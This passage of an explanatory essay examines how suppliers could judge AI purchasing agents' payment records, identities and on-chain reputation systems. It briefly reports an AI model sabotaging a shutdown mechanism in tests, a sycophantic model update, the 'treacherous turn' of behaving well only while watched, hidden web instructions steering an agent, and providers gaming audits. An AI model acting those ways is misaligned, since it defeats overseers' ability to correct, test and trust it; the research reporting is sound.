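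If substitution is rare, error rates this high make the check unreliable for judging a single reply. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies come from a substitute, and that the check flags 95% of those but also 3% of genuine replies. It would flag about 9.5 substituted replies and 29.7 genuine ones, so about three out of four flags would be false. One failed check is therefore weak evidence of substitution, though a provider whose replies failed far more than 3% of the time would deserve suspicion.

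Statistical tests need nothing from a service except the text it returns. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests and measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. One audit costs under $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, but the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a service's answers with those from a trusted provider of the same model.

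Both can examine a service that mixes genuine and substitute replies, but statistical tests have two known weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider that recognises the test questions could send only those to the real model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers because they add different hidden instructions to the model. It instead compares the tools a model chooses in set situations, which may suit agents better.

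These tests also examine a service only as it is now. If the manufacturer's provider passes in September, the supplier still doesn't know which model handled the March invoices. Proofs of inference can cover a particular old reply, but, like signatures, they need an outside checkpoint to show when the reply was written.

### A genuine record of a bad payment

Suppose the seller signs terms for 100 bearings but ships only 80. The price is within the manager's limits, the agent accepts the terms, and the processor signs a receipt for the payment. A proof of inference confirms that the expected model wrote the instruction to pay. Every signature and proof is valid, but the manufacturer has paid for 20 bearings it never received.

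The same could happen if hidden instructions on the seller's website persuaded the agent to buy poor-quality bearings. AP2's documentation acknowledges this risk, and AP2 relies on the manager's limits to contain the loss. Proving the inference wouldn't help, because the genuine model did produce that answer from that input. Song says his system doesn't guarantee that information from outside tools is true. Valid records also don't guarantee that a purchase is harmless to other people, since stolen bearings would come with the same kinds of signatures.

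Someone has to count the bearings or compare the order with an independent delivery record to discover the shortfall. Provenance is useful after that, because the seller can't easily deny having promised 100, and the manager can show that she never approved a higher price. Businesses have good reason to want provenance because it helps settle who is responsible for a bad transaction, but it doesn't show whether a transaction was good.

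### Adding up the records

If the processors are independent of the manufacturer, the 200 valid payment receipts establish for the supplier that at least 200 payments went through. The receipts may also show dealings with many different sellers over several months, which would be expensive to stage. Matching hashes connect each payment to its order, so the manufacturer can't attach a receipt for a small purchase to the terms of a large one.

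Small doubts add up as well. If each receipt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 were right would be

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

That hardly affects an estimate of the agent's usual behavior, but it matters for a claim that the agent never paid late. Errors may also come in groups. If one processor signed all 200 receipts and someone stole its key, all of them would be in doubt.

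The supplier can't tell how many receipts the manufacturer left out, no matter how many it receives. AP2 requires signed receipts for rejected payments too, but the manufacturer could forward only the successful ones. Purchases outside AP2 leave no AP2 receipts. If a mandate permits twelve monthly payments and only nine receipts appear, the supplier can't conclude that three are missing, because the mandate allows purchases without requiring them. And if the manufacturer picked the 200 receipts, the supplier can't use the share paid on time to estimate how often the manufacturer pays on time overall.

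A credential provider could supply part of the missing total, since under AP2 it is expected to store the payment receipts it gets. The provider could tell the supplier how many payments the agent had attempted with a particular card and how many had failed. But the current specification leaves others to set the rules for keeping and retrieving this evidence.

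## Identity and whose record it is

A complete record of payments doesn't establish which agent made them. Suppose the supplier obtains a complete and accurate record of 240 payments made under one key. Since January, the manufacturer may have replaced the model twice, rewritten the instructions and started running six copies. The supplier has to decide how much of the record applies to the agent now asking for credit.

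The answer depends on why the supplier finds the record informative. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes believing that a party is of a certain type from expecting it to act a certain way because it would otherwise lose future business. If the supplier is relying on what the agent is like, it should care about what produces the agent's behavior, mainly the model, instructions and memory. If it is relying on incentives, it should care about the manufacturer, which loses future business when the agent stops paying.

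### Upgrades, copies, subagents and sales

Six things might tie a record to an agent, and the table shows what happens to each in four common situations.

| | Model upgraded | Agent copied | Subagent does the work | Agent sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Same | Same if the copies share it | Often a different key | Same if the seller hands it over |
| Operator | Same | Usually the same | May differ | Different |
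| Model weights | Different | Same | May differ | Same at first |
| Instructions | Same unless edited | Same at first | Different | Same until the buyer edits them |
| Memory | Same if carried over | Same up to the split | Only what the parent agent passes on | Same if included |
| Running instance | Usually new | New | New | New if it moves to another machine |

Only the key can stay the same through all four, and only if the operator shares it with every copy, subagent and buyer, but then no one can use it to tell them apart.

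An upgrade doesn't change the manufacturer's incentives, but it weakens the evidence about what the agent is like. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which kept the product's name but made the model try so hard to please users that it validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions. They compare a gradually updated agent to the Ship of Theseus, a ship whose crew replaces its planks one by one, and find no principle that settles how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

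A supplier doesn't need to settle that if it knows when the changes happened. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that a system get a new identifier whenever its underlying model changes, and that a fine-tuned version link to the original. If 180 of the 240 payments came before the latest upgrade, the supplier could give more weight to the 60 that came after it.

Copies share a history up to the moment they split. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, with a link to the common ancestor. That seems right for judging what the copies are like, but giving them credit raises another problem. Ten copies could each show a different supplier the same record of 240 payments on the same afternoon, and all ten debts would have to be paid from one bank account. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying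 it to particular hardware.

When an agent uses subagents, its record may describe the work of a team. If the manufacturer's agent hands invoices to a subagent that runs on a cheaper model, the supplier should ask whether the same arrangement will handle its own invoices. Arbel and colleagues use a fictional story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to reconstruct which agents were involved. A person lets an assistant speed up their home internet, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

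Chan and colleagues propose linking each subagent's ID to the agent that created it, so that investigators could follow the links back to a user. But a user can avoid the link by pasting the first agent's inputs into a new session by hand.

When an AI agent is sold, the incentives behind it change, but almost everything else can stay the same. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) gives the example of a seller of goods that buys the purchasing agent a company uses to compare sellers. The new owner keeps the agent's software and domain name but nudges it to recommend the owner's products. The agent's history of impartial advice is genuine, but the new owner has a reason to stop it from being impartial. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which helped develop the Agent Name Service, a proposed standard meant to reveal changes of ownership or software. The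 example is sound despite his interest in that standard.

### What current schemes identify

Most existing identifiers establish less than the supplier needs to know. Some identify a piece of software, which thousands of customers may run at once, while others identify a single running instance of it. Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed how OAuth, a widely used system for granting software access to online accounts, has blurred this distinction.

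| Scheme | What it identifies | Why it may not carry a history |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised identifier (DID) | Whoever controls a key | The holder can make a new one without asking a central registry |
| Workload identity, such as SPIFFE | A process running on a particular machine | The credential is short-lived |
| OAuth client | An application known to a service | Many instances may share it |
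| Agent ID, as Chan and colleagues propose | One instance, with links to related ones | Someone has to issue the ID and maintain the links |

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe DIDs as a way for agents to prove their identity without depending on a single provider. That independence is as useful to an agent that wants to leave a bad record behind as it is to an honest one.

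A workload identity is more closely tied to what is running. An authority checks properties of the process requesting a SPIFFE credential before issuing it. Otsuka and colleagues note that this authenticates the container but not its contents, so the supplier would learn only that an approved process was running.

OAuth access tokens are specific to one service. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), these tokens can't link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or a subagent's actions to its parent's. Many agents also lack their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a service. A payment history under a shared key could mix the work of several agents.

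In the 2024 proposal, an instance is roughly one chat session, with its user and history. Its ID combines an identifier for the system with one for the instance, and can include other information such as past incidents. To rely on the ID, the supplier would have to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the stated issuer created it, that it belongs to this instance, and that the issuer is trustworthy. The paper suggests using existing cryptography to check all of these except the issuer's trustworthiness.

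Under this definition, a purchasing agent that starts a new session for each of 240 invoices would be 240 instances, each with a history of one payment. The proposal allows for this by letting an ID link to incidents at different levels, such as one instance, one user or every copy of a system. When deciding on credit, the supplier would probably want the combined history of the manufacturer's agents, divided by model version. Chan and colleagues leave open how people who run their own agents would get IDs. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such frameworks would be practical at scale.

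### Cheap names and the cost to newcomers

The supplier could trust every new agent until it fails to pay, but a defaulter might come back under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how this possibility harms everyone else.

In each round of their model, players pair off at random. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. A fraction α of the players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

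If names are permanent, players can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except recent cheats. But when names are free, a cheat earns the extra 1 and returns as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop all cooperation after any cheating, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end it for everyone.

In a sturdier arrangement, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to build a history. Anyone who drops a bad name has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick mention that when people trade cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation has to send a card first and hope that the other reciprocates. Similarly, a supplier can ask new customers to pay in advance.

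The paper proves that no other equilibrium does much better. Established players have to expect more than newcomers do, or they would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for an established player to cheat a newcomer, because that reduces the pair's combined earnings by 1, while mutual cheating reduces them by 2. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the highest average payoff per round is

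1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under permanent names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, it is about 0.947, a loss of roughly 5%. Honest newcomers bear most of the loss, since they can't show that they aren't returning cheats.

A fee for each new name could replace the dues. In a similar model by Cabral, a seller saves e by supplying a bad product and values next period's money at a fraction δ of today's. Honesty then pays only if a new name costs more than e/δ. If cheating saves €500 and δ is 0.95, the name must cost more than €526. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor newcomers. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 before leaving.

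New names are at least as easy for agents to get as they were for people on the internet in 2001, and mistakes are common enough that collective punishment would not work. Two of the model's other assumptions fit agents less well. One is that everyone has a reliable public history, which agents mostly lack. The other is that each player uses one name at a time, whereas an operator can keep one agent in good standing and cheat through another. Both differences probably make newcomers' dues higher than the formula gives.

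### One party with many identities

An operator can also use several names at once to vouch for itself. If the manufacturer controlled forty of the "sellers" that signed its receipts, the supplier would be counting one opinion forty times. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) introduced the name "Sybils" for such false identities and asked whether a stranger could detect them without a central authority.

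A stranger has direct evidence that two remote parties are distinct only if together they do something one alone could not. The stranger might therefore send each a puzzle that takes a lot of computing and reject any party that misses the deadline. Douceur proves four limits on this approach.

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down.
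- If the tests happen at different times, one party can take them in turn and acquire any number of identities.
- If q accepted identities can vouch for a new one, then a party that controls q of them can create as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, it could gain 100/5 = 20.

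Avoiding all this would require participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and a vouching threshold higher than the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks in 2002. They seem even less realistic for agents, because operators range from hobbyists to companies with data centres, and agents arrive at all hours. Puzzles meant to take up a person's time don't help either, because an agent can solve them.

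The result allows for authorities, including indirect ones. A bank that checks its customers' documents, or a chip maker that puts one key in each processor, makes identities harder to multiply. The supplier then depends on how carefully that authority works. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate.

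### Buying a good name

A newcomer could avoid having to build a reputation by buying the name of someone who already has a good one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their past. In this model, if customers can't see when a name is sold, there is always a market for good names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy them.

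If only good firms bought good names, customers would pay more to any firm with one. A bad firm could then buy a good name and charge the higher price until customers noticed, so bad firms would buy names too. As Friedman and Resnick describe the model, names can pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless.

Hidden sales are easy to imagine for agents, since a private key can be handed over by copying a short file. The seller can keep a copy too, so two parties might do business under the same name. But the assumption that a name is the only asset holds only if the buyer gets just the key. A buyer who also gets the model, instructions and memory has much of what made the agent punctual, though not the old owner's bank balance or reasons to pay.

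Making sales public wouldn't necessarily end the trade in names. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, finds equilibria in which customers see a respected name change hands and continue to trust it, and in which competent firms can distinguish themselves. A market for names can even encourage good behavior, an argument Friedman and Resnick credit to later work by Tadelis. An operator about to shut down its agent has little reason to pay the last invoices, but being able to sell the name gives it a reason to protect the name's reputation until the sale. The supplier would still want to know the date of the sale, for the same reason it wants the date of an upgrade.

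### Whether past conduct predicts future conduct

Now suppose nothing has changed. The same operator runs the same model with the same instructions, and the agent has paid 200 invoices in a row on time. If the next invoice is like the earlier ones and each is independently late with the same probability p, the supplier can be 95% confident that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The calculation doesn't cover new kinds of invoices. If the 200 invoices were all in euros and below €2,000, it gives little information about a disputed bill in yen worth €50,000.

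People's habits don't always carry over to new situations either, but AI models are a particular worry because nobody fully controls how they generalise from the examples and rewards used to train them. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy might learn not to urinate indoors, or it might learn only to avoid the living room. Its record would be clean under either lesson until it was allowed into another room.

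In tests published by Palisade Research in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction to permit a shutdown referred to the machine instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more when told they would never run again. These are old models in artificial situations, so the rates are weak evidence of how purchasing agents behave in late 2026. But the tests show that a small change in wording can alter a model's conduct, and a payment history wouldn't reveal which wordings matter.

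A harder case is an agent that behaves well because the stakes have been low. Cabral's model of lending shows how this can happen without any change in the borrower. Suppose each order costs the manufacturer €1,000 and earns it €100 after it pays, and that it values profit from the next order at 95% of profit now. If it defaults, it keeps the €1,000 but loses all future orders, which are worth

€100 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = €1,900

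Paying is clearly better. Now the supplier ships an order of size L with the same profit margin. The manufacturer gains 0.1L + €1,900 by paying and L by defaulting, so it pays only if

L ≤ €1,900 / 0.9 ≈ €2,111

A dishonest manufacturer would pay for any number of €1,000 orders and default on the first one for €5,000. Until then, its record would be the same as an honest manufacturer's. If it could return under a new name for free, it would lose less by defaulting, and the limit would be lower.

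The same could be true of the model itself. AI safety researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak or under observation and stops once it can defect successfully. Arbel and colleagues note that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, so the difficulty exists even if purchasing agents aren't plotting. More payments of the usual size wouldn't distinguish them. The supplier learns more from a few past occasions when the agent could have gained a lot by defaulting and didn't, provided the agent didn't recognise them as tests.

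A record is therefore most useful for decisions similar in size and kind to the ones it covers. The supplier can limit how much the agent may owe at once, to keep the temptation within the range the agent has already resisted.

### Holding a person or firm responsible

Much of this matters less if the supplier can sue the manufacturer, which owes the money whichever model sent the payment. A supplier that knows the manufacturer's legal name can check the company's accounts and rely on the courts. For trade credit, the company's accounts and legal liability are probably better evidence than any history of the agent.

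In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call the general technique identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its owner. Arbel and colleagues call the result "thin" identity, because it connects actions to people without specifying where one agent ends and another begins.

They argue that this isn't enough. The responsible person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by an employee, which is why the law punishes the employee too. They propose the "A-corp", a company with publicly disclosed human owners and AI managers. It would own property, sign contracts with a digital certificate and pay damages from its own funds. They argue that the AI managers would guard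 the company's assets and avoid liability, because AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal.

With an A-corp, the supplier would know who owes the money. But a company with €500 in its account is a poor debtor even if its identity is clear, and a single large gain could still outweigh everything it stood to lose. The claim that A-corps would develop stable goals also depends on badly run ones failing over time, which doesn't protect a supplier who deals with one before it fails.

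Linking agents to legal identities so that someone can be held liable can harm people who have done nothing wrong, because it means collecting personal information that thieves could steal or governments demand. Chan and colleagues warn in the same paper that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. In their 2024 paper, they add that services could track an agent's ID across the web, as they do with cookies, or use it to rank and exclude users. If services accepted only IDs from large deployers, people who run their own agents would have to stop doing so or lose access to those services.

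Some of this disclosure is avoidable. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it. A trusted intermediary could also hold the owner's identity and reveal it only in a dispute. The owner could then still be sued, but people who trade with the agent without a dispute wouldn't learn the owner's name.

Friedman and Resnick propose a middle option, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one pseudonym per market. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if through carbon paper inside a sealed envelope, so it can't later connect the pseudonym to the person. Someone who cheats can't get a second pseudonym for that market. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first.

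For agents, the intermediary would have to decide what counts as one person. If each company gets one identifier, a manufacturer with ten subsidiaries gets ten more chances to start over. If each human owner gets one, all of an owner's agents in that market share one history, and one agent's late payment counts against the rest. That would be fair enough for credit, since the agents may all draw on the same account, but harsh on an owner whose other agents run on different models and do unrelated work.

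## Reputation built from others' reports

Even if the supplier knows whose record it is reading, it might prefer to ask the manufacturer's other sellers what they think of the agent. Their answers, such as one seller's rating of 90 out of 100, would form a reputation, which sums up opinions. A verified history instead contains evidence of particular events, such as a bank's signed statement that €1,990 reached that seller on 8 May.

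Ratings can cover things that payment records leave out, such as whether the agent was reasonable about a damaged delivery, but they are harder to check. If the seller posts its rating on a blockchain, the entry proves that a certain account posted it, but not that the account belongs to a seller or that the manufacturer ever bought anything from it. One such set of ratings is a history of what various accounts have posted about an agent, though Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes it as a "public, append-only history of how an agent has actually performed".

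### The three ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard defines three registries.

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, which the owner can transfer. The token links to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and how to reach it.
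- The Reputation Registry holds ratings. Any account can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Validators might rerun a task with their own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof or an attestation from a TEE.

For each rating, the blockchain stores only a number, its decimal places, up to two tags naming what it measures, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it. Reviewers can link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check the file. Withdrawing a rating marks it without deleting it, so an agent can't hide a bad rating the way the manufacturer could leave a late payment off its list. But if an unhappy seller never posts a rating, the registry has no record of the complaint.

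The standard leaves outside services to turn ratings into scores, detect Sybil identities and decide which reviewers deserve trust.

The rules for posting a rating have loosened. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks could still inflate fake agents' reputations. The deployed version has neither rule, so agents can't choose who rates them, but accounts that have never dealt with an agent can rate it.

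### What the ratings looked like by May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the linked files and recorded fees and payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
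| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and on Base, 37% had none. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but these were often copies. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covered 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain. The figures of 3%, 4% and 15% may also be too high, because the paper's summary refers to live services but its method counts any service listed in a valid file.

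Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and the deployed registry met none of them.

Ratings can be compared only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. Some reviewers used the number for a score out of 100, while others used it for a yes-or-no answer, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 entries were above 100, and 730 of these were revenues. Filtering by tag doesn't solve the problem, because entries tagged "review" on Ethereum mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were also practically uncorrelated (0.05).

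A few hostile ratings should also not be able to move an agent's average without limit. The registry accepts almost any number, so one extreme entry can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. A fixed range of 0 to 100 would only partly solve this, because most agents have so few ratings that a single rating can still move the average a lot. On each chain, one more rating of 100 would lift the median agent above 90, the study's threshold for trust. An agent's median rating is much harder to distort than its average, because about half the ratings would have to be false.

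Ratings should reflect real interactions, but between 98.7% and 100% of those on each chain came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The team also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment required by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The paper calls the remaining 93.8% a conservative estimate of the share of reviewers without payment backing, but that holds only for this type of payment, because a customer who paid by card or in another currency would also count as having no payment history.

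Manipulating a score should cost more than it could earn. Posting a rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there with identifiable x402 payments, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. Both amounts are tiny, and an agent's income isn't the same as what a fraudster could steal. But the registry doesn't make a false rating more expensive when more money depends on it.

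### How certain the Sybil count is

A new blockchain account needs money to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account first sent money to each reviewer, then traced these first payments back to a common source. They treated reviewers with the same source as one possible campaign, even if the reviewers worked on different chains.

Accounts funded from the same source aren't necessarily controlled by the same person. An exchange can pay withdrawals to thousands of strangers from one account, and a company might fund accounts for its customers. The team excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as sources, but doesn't mention doing the same for exchanges. It calls the groups "candidate" campaigns and gives no error rate. The percentages therefore show how many reviewers share a source of funds. The number of real Sybils could be lower, or it could be higher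 because the method can't link accounts that one person funded from different sources.

The largest groups' behavior makes them look much more suspicious. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one source posted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents. That is nearly three quarters of all ratings on the chain, and 73.2% of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

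These are very unlikely to be independent customers, but automated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest. A service that tests thousands of agents and posts the results might leave a similar pattern. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged accounts wrote 96.3% of the ratings. Whatever the reviewers' motives, a supplier can infer very little from a large number of ratings there about how many customers an agent has had.

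More recent figures suggest that ratings are still concentrated. Around 1 December 2026, ASPERN, a little-known tracker of blockchain activity, counted 911,582 ratings across Ethereum-compatible chains on its *rating changes* page. Ten addresses had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92% had exactly one rater, so their "average" was one account's opinion. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also found that agents rarely interacted with one another through the standard and that the network of ratings was sparse.

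### Whether anyone should use the raw average

ERC-8004 never presented the raw average as a trust signal. Anyone who asks the registry for an average has to name the reviewers to count, and the specification warns that counting everyone invites Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this. A supplier that already knows ten of the manufacturer's sellers could count only their ratings.

One advantage of the registry is that every rating is public, so outsiders could find the suspicious groups. They couldn't have done this with ratings in a private company's database.

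But a supplier new to the market doesn't know which reviewers to choose. The standard's designers expected other services to start rating the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that such services didn't exist yet. Helixa, a reputation service, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the raw average, but this helps only people who use Helixa. So the reply works better as a defense of the specification than as help for a stranger who wants to use the registry today.

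Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard include:

- a single test for whether a registered agent is live,
- a list of tags with fixed units and ranges,
- a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence,
- a link from every rating to a verifiable payment or task,
- a cost of influencing a score that rises with the money at stake,
- a default filter that limits the combined influence of accounts with shared funding.

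The link to a payment is probably the most useful of these, provided someone checks it. Reviewers can already declare a proof of payment, but on Base, flagged accounts wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a declared proof, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The funding filter would be easier to introduce, but it could reduce the influence of honest reviewers who happened to use the same exchange.

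The team sent its findings to the Ethereum group behind the standard and took the group's comments into account in the paper. The standard has since spread to more chains, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of its Validation Registry on a main network. 0G Labs (2026) announced that its blockchain had joined the standard on 11 June, and named only the identity and reputation registries.

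Developers are nonetheless preparing for validation. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one team describes connecting its system for resolving disputes about computing tasks to the validation interface on a test network. A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, would let a network of validators answer a request, because a single validator might take a bribe or collude with the agent.

Others in the thread want to rely less on opinion. One contributor calls for "measurements, not ratings". Another has built a test system in which agents deposit money before accepting work, and the client receives the deposit if the agent fails. A deposit would give the client some compensation even if the agent's ratings were false.

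### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a reputation service for agents and the tools and data sources they use. An agent looks up a tool or another agent before using it, then posts a rating from 0 to 1, which a small language model can write automatically. Cairn is designed so that one rating can't move a score very far and old ratings lose their influence.

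For each thing it rates, Cairn keeps a running total of good evidence, α, and one of bad evidence, β. Both start at 1. A rating s with weight w changes them to

α + ws and β + w(1 − s)

The weight is normally 1, or less if the reviewer has only inspected the tool without using it. Cairn then calculates the average, μ, the amount of evidence, n, and its confidence, c:

μ = α / (α + β), n = α + β − 2, c = n / (n + 3)

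The published score is cμ + (1 − c)/2. With little evidence, it stays close to 0.5.

If a new agent receives one rating of zero, then α = 1 and β = 2, so μ is 1/3, c is 1/4 and the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. If it instead receives ten perfect ratings in quick succession, its score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.82. But the evidence halves every three days, so the score would fall to about 0.72 after three days without new ratings.

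A three-day half-life suits a web service that might break overnight, but not a customer that pays in thirty days. Ten half-lives would pass before an invoice fell due, so even a perfect record from the month before would count for almost nothing. Cairn's operator can choose a longer half-life, but an agent that starts behaving badly would then keep its good score for longer.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations with 100 random starting points. The scores for unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. Cairn also caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then started giving wrong answers. It coped with a minority of reviewers who slandered everyone else, but as their share approached half, it began to flag nearly all the honest agents.

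Cairn's assumption of an honest majority is a serious limitation in an open market. If most of the reviewers that Xiong and colleagues flagged really are dishonest, the assumption would fail on all three chains. Cairn requires a key to post ratings, so its operator could restrict who gets one, but then users would have to trust the operator's choice.

How agents use the scores also affects how well Cairn detects liars. When simulated agents refused to deal with anyone scoring below 0.5, Cairn's detection accuracy was 0.07, where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.00 when agents chose partners at random. Agents with low scores got no more work, so nobody gathered the evidence needed to identify the liars among them with confidence.

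The team also tested whether agents could find the right tool from a description of their task. The tool the agent had actually used appeared in the first five results for 65% of 894 queries. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the figure was only 34%. So a supplier that searches and finds no warnings about a customer shouldn't take that as a good sign.

In another test, a language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03) but largely agreed with a second model's ratings (0.85). This agreement suggests that models can apply Cairn's rating guidelines fairly consistently. The test is weak evidence about trustworthiness, because the models judged what agents wrote without an independent record of how they behaved.

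### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money honest agents can lose instead of scoring the agents they deal with. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if the links of trust connecting the buyer to the provider have enough unused capacity for the full amount.

The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, equal in value to the payment. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost.

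Suppose honest agents have extended €10 of trust to each of two accounts that belong to a fraudster. Any payment from an honest agent to the fraudster has to cross one of those links, so at most €20 can be at risk at any time. The fraudster could create thousands of accounts and have them extend €1,000 of trust to one another, but the limit would still be €20. In general,

F ≤ C

where F is the most that honest agents can lose at a given moment, and C is the total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones.

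In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed at this limit. Under two simpler policies, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. These policies were weak baselines because neither had any defence against Sybils.

AgentValve blocked many ordinary payments when tested on a trust network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions. Of 100 attempted payments, half went through with the loosest limits on the number and length of routes, and only 13 with the tightest. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of the payments under any limits. In a larger and more densely connected artificial network, nearly all payments went through under the looser limits. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market but turn away many honest newcomers in a young one. Processing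 a common payment would cost roughly $0.04 to $0.21.

AgentValve needs some honest participants, called trust roots, to extend the first trust, but it doesn't need an honest majority of reviewers. A new provider can buy a starting link from a trust root by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. This is a version of the entry fee for new names that Friedman and Resnick considered, and it makes a fraudster with many accounts pay for each starting link.

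The guarantee covers losses at one moment but doesn't limit the total over time. A provider can earn more trust through good work before it cheats. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the capacity and the same provider can cheat again. Dishonest buyers can also tie up capacity that others need.

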